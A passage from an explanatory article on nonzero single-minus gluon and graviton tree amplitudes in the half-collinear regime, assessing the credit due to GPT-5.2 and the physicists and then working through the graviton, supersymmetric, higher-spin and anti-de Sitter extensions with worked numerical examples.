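Some coverage credited the models with the whole discovery. Future Humanism's *The 12-Hour Proof* (2026) claimed that GPT‑5.2 "discovered the textbook answer was wrong" after people had missed it for 40 years. But the same article describes the model's task as simplifying single-minus amplitudes, which makes sense only if someone already had nonzero expressions to simplify. It also lists Harvard, Cambridge, the Institute for Advanced Study and Vanderbilt under verification, but these are the physicists' own institutions, so this is not independent confirmation.

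NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula* credited GPT‑5.2 with "overturning assumptions of zero amplitude". The headline is broadly consistent with OpenAI's account, in which the internal model rederived the formula during its 12-hour run, but the claim about the zero is wrong. A single nonzero four-gluon amplitude is enough to disprove the statement that these amplitudes always vanish, and the physicists had calculated amplitudes for up to six gluons before GPT‑5.2 Pro simplified them.

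Lupsasca told the Harvard Gazette that this was "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". He co-wrote the paper and works at OpenAI, so he has a stake in that claim. The claim is defensible if "discovery" means the formula for the decay region, but not if it means the finding that the amplitudes are nonzero. The Gazette overstated the result when it wrote that the internal model solved the problem "in its entirety", because the proof covers only the decay region and Guevara found a general formula later.

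Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) gives a more careful account, though Anthropic competes with OpenAI. It says the physicists chose the problem and the kinematic regime, while GPT‑5.2 contributed the simplified expressions and the conjecture. In its view, the nonzero amplitude is the main result and would have been interesting even without the formula.

This division is mostly right, but it understates the models' part. Anthropic reports the proof when describing how the work was done but omits it when summarizing GPT‑5.2's contribution. It also traces the key insight, including the idea that the half-collinear regime was worth investigating, to Witten and to Roiban and colleagues. Neither paper suggests investigating that regime. Witten dismissed the case, and the formula of Roiban and colleagues leaves it out.

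After the announcement, jakubkrys asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to examine the textbook argument that these amplitudes vanish. It found the flaw, but only after he gave it a hint. He puts his own chance of doing as well with the same prompt below 50%. The test suggests that a model could do this reasoning once someone directed it to the right place, whereas the physicists found the flaw without such a hint.

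### What other physicists said

Nima Arkani-Hamed, of the Institute for Advanced Study, is one of two physicists quoted in OpenAI's announcement who are not authors of the paper. He wrote that he had been curious about these "highly degenerate scattering processes" since he first came across them about fifteen years earlier. He added that finding simple formulas had always been fiddly, that he had long suspected computers could automate it, and that this example seemed especially well suited to AI.

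Nathaniel Craig, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the preprint "journal-level research" and a template for checking insights from language models. Both physicists commented favourably, but neither says he checked the proof.

Arkani-Hamed also had ties to the project. He works at the same institute as Guevara, and the preprint thanks him for useful discussions. It thanks Spradlin and Volovich too, who wrote the 2004 paper with a third physicist. It does not mention Craig, but his comment also appeared in an announcement written by Lupsasca. In the acknowledgments, Strominger thanks OpenAI for its hospitality and says the project was completed there.

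### The graviton transcript

OpenAI disclosed more about the sequel, in which the same five authors extended the result to gravitons. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (4 March 2026), the authors gave GPT‑5.2 Pro the finished gluon paper and asked it to construct the corresponding amplitudes for gravity. The model solved the problem with the directed matrix-tree theorem, which expresses a sum over tree-shaped graphs as a determinant. It also wrote a preliminary draft of the paper. OpenAI published a transcript of this first exchange.

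The extension to gravitons was not routine, because gravity requires different identities and theorems, and jakubkrys estimates that experienced researchers would have needed weeks or months. The model began that work with a complete paper that explained the loophole, defined the half-collinear regime and proved a similar formula. No such paper existed for the gluon work. He suspects from the graviton transcript that the gluon work also needed little prompting, but that transcript cannot show what the physicists supplied in place of a paper.

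The authors kept working with GPT‑5.2 Pro after the first exchange and found that the graviton amplitudes are consistent with an infinite-dimensional symmetry that Penrose had studied in classical gravity. OpenAI says they spent much of the time between the two papers checking derivations and writing up the results rather than finding new formulas.

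## Where else do these amplitudes appear?

The symmetry that Penrose studied generates solutions of self-dual gravity, the gravitational counterpart of self-dual Yang–Mills theory. Both theories have a great variety of classical solutions, yet their tree amplitudes seemed to vanish for four or more particles. The half-collinear amplitudes may help explain this mismatch. They also have counterparts in supersymmetric theories, theories with particles of higher spin, and curved space.

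### The self-dual puzzle

A classical gluon field is self-dual if it contains only waves of positive helicity. Its magnetic part is then a fixed multiple of its electric part. In Minkowski space this multiple is imaginary, so every nontrivial self-dual field there is complex, as Miller notes. Self-dual fields can be real in Klein space.

In light-cone gauge, a single matrix-valued field Φ describes the whole self-dual field, and it obeys

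□Φ = −i√2 g [∂ᵤΦ, ∂_wΦ].

Here □ is the wave operator, u and w are two of the coordinates, and the bracket on the right is a commutator. A single plane wave solves this equation exactly because its commutator vanishes. Several waves interact. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s how to construct solutions with twistor methods.

Tree amplitudes should encode these solutions, because the same procedure generates both. Miller sets it out as follows:

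1. Add up n plane waves, each multiplied by a small number aᵢ.
2. Insert the sum into the right-hand side of the equation, solve for the correction to Φ, and repeat with the corrected field.
3. Pick out the part of the solution proportional to a₁a₂⋯aₙ. This is the Berends–Giele current.
4. As before, multiply by P² and let it go to zero to get the tree amplitude with n + 1 particles.

A simple example is a field φ that obeys □φ = −(g/2)φ². Two waves with momenta k₁ and k₂ generate a third with momentum k₁ + k₂ and strength a₁a₂g/(k₁ + k₂)². The last step cancels the denominator and leaves the three-particle amplitude, which is g up to a constant.

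In their graviton paper, Guevara and colleagues ask how nearly trivial amplitudes could encode Penrose's rich solutions. Part of the answer is that the last step of computing an amplitude discards most of the solution. The current for plus gluons is nonzero at generic momenta, so the waves do affect one another, but the amplitude keeps only the part of the response that is itself a free wave and could travel away. Similarly, solitons in one dimension interact when they meet but come out with their shapes unchanged. The zero amplitudes are therefore consistent with rich solutions, though they seemed to contain almost no information about them.

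Half-collinear waves, by contrast, have massless total momentum, so the right-hand side of the equation drives Φ at a frequency at which it can oscillate freely. The response grows instead of remaining bounded, and this resonance appears as P² = 0 in the denominator. The new amplitudes describe what these resonances contribute once the iε has made them well defined.

It is still unclear whether the amplitudes contain enough information to recover the classical solutions. Guevara and colleagues prove that the amplitudes are nonzero and find that one symmetry underlies both the amplitudes and the solutions, but they do not reconstruct any of Penrose's solutions from amplitudes.

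The nonzero trees also matter for celestial holography, the search for a two-dimensional theory that reproduces four-dimensional scattering. A quantum self-dual theory has only single-minus trees and one-loop all-plus amplitudes, because its only vertex is (++−). Every tree therefore has one external minus end, and joining it to a plus end makes a loop but leaves no minus end to make another. Miller points out that as long as the trees were thought to be zero, a two-dimensional dual had no classical scattering to reproduce.

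### Three and four gravitons

Gravitons are the hypothetical quanta of gravity, with helicity +2 or −2. They have no colour, so their amplitudes have no ordering, and the recursion includes every way of splitting a set of gravitons S into two groups A and B:

(P² + iε) × J(S) = sum over splits of [AB]² × J(A) × J(B).

The gluon recursion has [AB] in place of [AB]². For three particles, the delta functions again contribute a factor of 1/|[12]|. This leaves [12]/|[12]|, a sign, for gluons, and [12]²/|[12]|, an absolute value, for gravitons:

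M₁₂₃ = |[12]|.

With four gravitons, Guevara and colleagues find

M₁₂₃₄ = ½ ( |[12][34]| + |[13][24]| + |[14][23]| ).

The gluon formula has two products, one for each way of joining neighbours. Gravitons have no neighbours, so all three pairings appear.

The running four-gluon example has the arrows (−3, −4), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3). For gravitons with the same arrows, the three products are 8, 3 and 5, so M₁₂₃₄ = ½(8 + 3 + 5) = 8, which is the largest product. By the Schouten identity, the products add up to zero when each has the appropriate sign, so the largest always equals the sum of the other two. The four-graviton stripped amplitude is therefore always the largest product and vanishes only if all four arrows are parallel, whereas the gluon amplitude is zero in whole chambers.

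The graviton amplitude doesn't jump at walls either. Suppose z̃₃ varies while z̃₂ = 0, z̃₄ = 3 and ω = 1 for the plus particles. At z̃₃ = 0 the gluon amplitude jumps from 0 to 1. The graviton amplitude is 9 on both sides, and only its slope changes, from −6 to 0.

### A sum over trees

For gluons, the solution of the recursion contains chains that link each gluon to the next. Gravitons have no colour order, so the links can form any pattern that connects all the gravitons without closing a loop, called a Cayley tree. Each point of a Cayley tree is a particle and each link joins two particles, unlike in a Feynman diagram. There are 3 Cayley trees on three points, 16 on four and 125 on five.

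The vertex factors V and V̄ are now sums over Cayley trees. Each link between u and v contributes |[uv]|. Cutting the link separates the gravitons into two groups, A containing u and B containing v. A tree counts towards V̄ if [AB] and [uv] have the same sign for every link, and towards V if they have opposite signs for every link.

In the four-graviton example, graviton 1 is the minus graviton, and the trees connect gravitons 2, 3 and 4.

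| Links | Product of the \|[uv]\| | Counts towards V̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 and 3–4 | 1 × 2 = 2 | Yes |
| 2–4 and 3–4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Yes |
| 2–3 and 2–4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | No |

Cutting the link 2–3 in the last tree separates 2 and 4 from 3. The tree fails because the bracket of λ̃₂ + λ̃₄ with λ̃₃ is 1, while [23] is −1. No tree counts towards V, so the amplitude is 2 + 6 = 8, as before.

With more gravitons, the rest of the calculation is the same as for gluons, except that one divides the gravitons into groups in every possible way instead of cutting an ordered list. Guevara and colleagues solve this recursion explicitly. As for gluons, the solution is a sum over Feynman trees, but each vertex factor is now a sum over Cayley trees. Written out in full, the five-graviton amplitude already has 44 terms. Guevara and colleagues leave open whether the general solution simplifies.

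### The decay region for gravitons

The sum simplifies if one graviton comes in, the others go out, and exactly one outgoing graviton has a larger z̃ than the incoming one. The condition on z̃ was not necessary for gluons. As with gluons, V vanishes for outgoing particles, which leaves a single sum over Cayley trees.

The outlier is the outgoing graviton with the largest z̃. The sign conditions allow exactly those trees in which z̃ increases at every step along the path from any graviton to the outlier. Each such tree comes from linking every graviton except the outlier to one graviton with a larger z̃. These links can be chosen independently, so the sum over trees becomes a product of sums.

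In the example, graviton 4 is the outlier. Graviton 2 can link to 3 or 4, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. Graviton 3 can link only to 4, which gives 2. The product is 4 × 2 = 8. With ten gravitons, the same argument replaces 40,320 trees with a product of eight sums.

Guevara and colleagues derive this from the determinant in the directed matrix-tree theorem. Every entry below the diagonal is zero, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries.

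Momentum conservation puts each factor in a more symmetrical form:

Sₐ = ½ ( |[a1]| + |[a2]| + … + |[an]| ).

These are soft factors. When graviton a has very little energy, the amplitude is approximately Sₐ times the amplitude without that graviton. In the example, S₂ = ½(4 + 1 + 3) = 4 and S₃ = ½(1 + 1 + 2) = 2. The corresponding gluon factor contains only the signs of the brackets between the soft gluon and its two neighbours. The graviton factor is proportional to the soft graviton's energy, so the stripped graviton amplitude goes to zero as that energy does.

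### An infinite-dimensional symmetry

The symmetry group Lw₁₊∞ generates Penrose's self-dual solutions from empty space. For half-collinear gravitons, Guevara and colleagues express it as a rule for adding a graviton s to an amplitude:

M₁₂…ₙ = ½ × sum over i of |[si]| × M(without s, and with λ̃ᵢ replaced by λ̃ᵢ + λ̃ₛ).

In each term, graviton s transfers its momentum to one of the others. Expanding the rule in powers of the energy of s gives an infinite series of soft theorems, one for each power, starting with the soft factor above.

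For example, we can add graviton 2 to the three-graviton amplitude, with the same arrows as before.

| Graviton that absorbs 2 | \|[2i]\| | Three-graviton amplitude | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Half the total is again 8. Momentum conservation turns the three products into |[12][34]|, |[14][23]| and |[13][24]|, so the rule reproduces the four-graviton formula for any half-collinear momenta.

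For more gravitons, Guevara and colleagues derive the product of soft factors from the rule by assuming that the symmetry acts on single-minus amplitudes as it does on amplitudes with two minus gravitons, and that the amplitude is smooth inside each chamber of the decay region. The recursion gives the same product without assuming the symmetry, so the assumptions are at least consistent there. Guevara and colleagues do not know whether the symmetry also determines the amplitudes outside the decay region.

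The derivation uses the symmetry to build amplitudes from the three-graviton amplitude, which closely parallels how Penrose's construction uses it to build classical solutions from empty space. This parallel is the best evidence so far that the amplitudes and the classical solutions have the same structure, although it doesn't show how to convert one into the other.

### Supersymmetric versions

Brandhuber and colleagues extend the gluon amplitudes to N=4 super Yang–Mills theory. In the frame where every λ is (1, z), their superamplitude is

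i²⁻ⁿ × A₁₂…ₙ × δ(z₁ − z₂) ⋯ δ(z₁ − zₙ) × δ²(λ̃₁ + … + λ̃ₙ) × δ⁴(η₁ + … + ηₙ).

Only the last factor is new. The delta function of an anticommuting variable is the variable itself, so δ⁴ is a product of four sums, one for each of the four kinds of η. For every k, the term that makes particle k the minus gluon has coefficient 1, so it gives the original gluon amplitude.

The theory has a symmetry, called dual superconformal symmetry, that the ordinary Feynman rules do not make visible. To describe it, one draws the momenta head to tail as a closed polygon and uses the positions x₁, …, xₙ of its corners as variables, so that pᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁. The main test is inversion, which replaces each xᵢ by xᵢ/xᵢ² and should multiply a tree superamplitude by x₁²x₂²⋯xₙ². The earlier general proof relied on BCFW recursion, which misses the half-collinear amplitudes.

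The new proof uses the fact that every sign in the stripped amplitude compares two consecutive groups of gluons. The two groups specify three corners of the polygon, A, B and C, and the sign gives the orientation of triangle ABC. An inversion divides the bracket inside the sign by x_A²x_B²x_C². If these squares are positive, the sign does not change, so neither does the stripped amplitude. The remaining factors contribute x₁²x₂²⋯xₙ².

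In Klein space the squares xᵢ² can also be negative, and if their signs are mixed, the two terms of the four-gluon formula may behave differently. Brandhuber and colleagues avoid this by choosing an origin for which every xᵢ² is positive, which is possible because the amplitude depends only on differences between corners.

The proof extends the symmetry to the half-collinear sector but does not test the gluon values. Brandhuber and colleagues take the stripped amplitude from the gluon preprint, and their argument would still work if the coefficients in front of the signs were wrong.

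They also compare the superamplitude with an integral over a Grassmannian, the space of all k-dimensional planes through the origin of an n-dimensional space. Physicists had already used such integrals to obtain the rational parts of tree amplitudes with k minus gluons. For k = 1 the planes are lines, which one can label by n numbers c₁, …, cₙ up to a common factor. The integrand is 1/(c₁c₂⋯cₙ) times delta functions that impose

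λᵢ = cᵢλ, sum of cᵢλ̃ᵢ = 0 and sum of cᵢηᵢ = 0.

The first condition defines the half-collinear regime and the second is momentum conservation. The delta functions fix all the c's, and the integral gives every factor of the superamplitude except the power of i and the stripped amplitude.

Brandhuber and colleagues hope that a more refined choice of real contour will supply the missing integer. They identify the chambers with regions in the space of the c's, with boundaries where some c or a sum of c's is zero. This cannot be right as stated, because in the frame above every cᵢ equals 1, yet the four-gluon amplitude can be −1, 0 or 1 depending on the λ̃'s. A contour prescription that reproduces these values would also have to involve the λ̃'s, and Brandhuber and colleagues do not construct one.

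The same approach works for N=8 supergravity, the gravitational theory with the most supersymmetry. Each particle has eight η's, and absolute values replace the signs. Brandhuber and colleagues observe that the required symmetries and scaling determine the three- and four-graviton stripped amplitudes up to an overall factor. They also suspect a double copy, a relation that builds gravity amplitudes from two sets of gauge-theory quantities, but do not identify the two sets.

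### From gluons to any spin

Serrani and Skvortsov provide such a relation by comparing the vertices of different self-dual theories. In light-cone gauge, each vertex is the self-dual Yang–Mills vertex times an extra factor, which is a colour-dependent number for gluons and a second bracket [AB] for gravitons. Both factors satisfy the Jacobi identity, the defining property of a Lie algebra, so a formula that uses no other property of colour also works for gravitons once brackets replace the colour factors.

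For four particles this gives

M₁₂₃₄ = [12][34] × A₁₂₃₄ + [13][24] × A₁₃₂₄.

In the running example, the two gluon amplitudes are 1 and 0, so the right-hand side is 8 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 8. The Schouten identity shows that the formula agrees with the sum of three absolute values for all half-collinear momenta. The agreement helps check both sets of results, because Guevara and colleagues derived the graviton amplitude from a separate recursion.

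The relation also applies to theories with massless particles of spin greater than 2. Such theories are hard to construct, and a theorem of Weinberg's about low-energy particles implies that they have essentially no scattering in flat space. Self-dual versions exist, and the largest, chiral higher-spin gravity, contains particles of every spin. Its tree amplitudes vanish at generic momenta, but Serrani and Skvortsov show that they can be nonzero in the half-collinear regime.

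The simplest case is a higher-spin version of self-dual Yang–Mills theory. If the plus particles have spins s₁, s₂, …, the minus particle must have spin

s = 1 + (s₁ − 1) + (s₂ − 1) + …

For example, plus particles of spins 2, 2 and 1 can interact with a minus particle of spin 3. The amplitude equals the gluon amplitude times a factor of (⟨rn⟩/⟨ri⟩)^(2sᵢ − 2) for each plus particle i of spin sᵢ, where n labels the minus particle. In the frame where all the λ's are equal, these factors are 1, so the stripped amplitude is the same integer as for gluons.

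Of the follow-up papers, Serrani and Skvortsov's contains the most independent check of the four-gluon amplitude. Neither co-wrote the gluon preprint, and they evaluate both diagrams themselves, although they knew the expected answer and use the same iε prescription. For more than four gluons, they rely on the preprint's values.

### Curved space

Heuveline and colleagues study self-dual Yang–Mills theory in four-dimensional anti-de Sitter space (AdS₄), which has constant negative curvature and a three-dimensional boundary. They calculate correlators instead of scattering amplitudes. These correlators relate the values of the gluon field at different points on the boundary.

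The self-dual theory is a limit of ordinary Yang–Mills theory with a θ term added. This term gives the self-dual and anti-self-dual parts of the field separate couplings, g₊ and g₋, and sending g₋ to zero suppresses the anti-self-dual part. The θ term has no effect on Feynman diagrams in flat space, but in AdS₄ it can matter because of the boundary.

The boundary conditions must be compatible with this limit. If the field is fixed at the boundary, a positive-helicity gluon reflects as a negative-helicity one, and no nontrivial self-dual field remains. Heuveline and colleagues therefore use Neumann conditions, which let the boundary field vary. Some diagrams still diverge as g₋ goes to zero, but the divergences cancel in the tree correlators they checked, which have up to four gluons.

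Only momentum along the boundary is conserved. Each gluon has a boundary momentum of length kᵢ, and the sum E of these lengths acts as a total energy. An interaction at distance z from the boundary contributes a factor that falls off as e^(−Ez), and integrating over all z gives 1/E. As E approaches zero, which requires complex momenta, interactions far from the boundary dominate, so the boundary no longer matters and the coefficient of 1/E is the flat-space amplitude.

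With three or four gluons, only the single-minus correlator has this pole. For four gluons, the pole's coefficient gives the half-collinear amplitude discussed earlier. This is only a partly independent check of the preprint. Heuveline and colleagues do not extract amplitudes with more than four gluons.

The results of Heuveline and colleagues also bear on the self-dual puzzle. In AdS₄ several tree correlators are nonzero at generic momenta, including the all-plus one for four gluons. For correlators with two plus gluons and any number of minus gluons, they find a closed formula that has no pole at E = 0 when there are more than three gluons. These correlators depend on the choice of gauge, so they are not observable themselves, but they are used to build observable quantities. They still show that the self-dual theory has a rich tree-level structure even where the corresponding flat-space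 amplitudes, which are given by the coefficient of 1/E alone, are zero.
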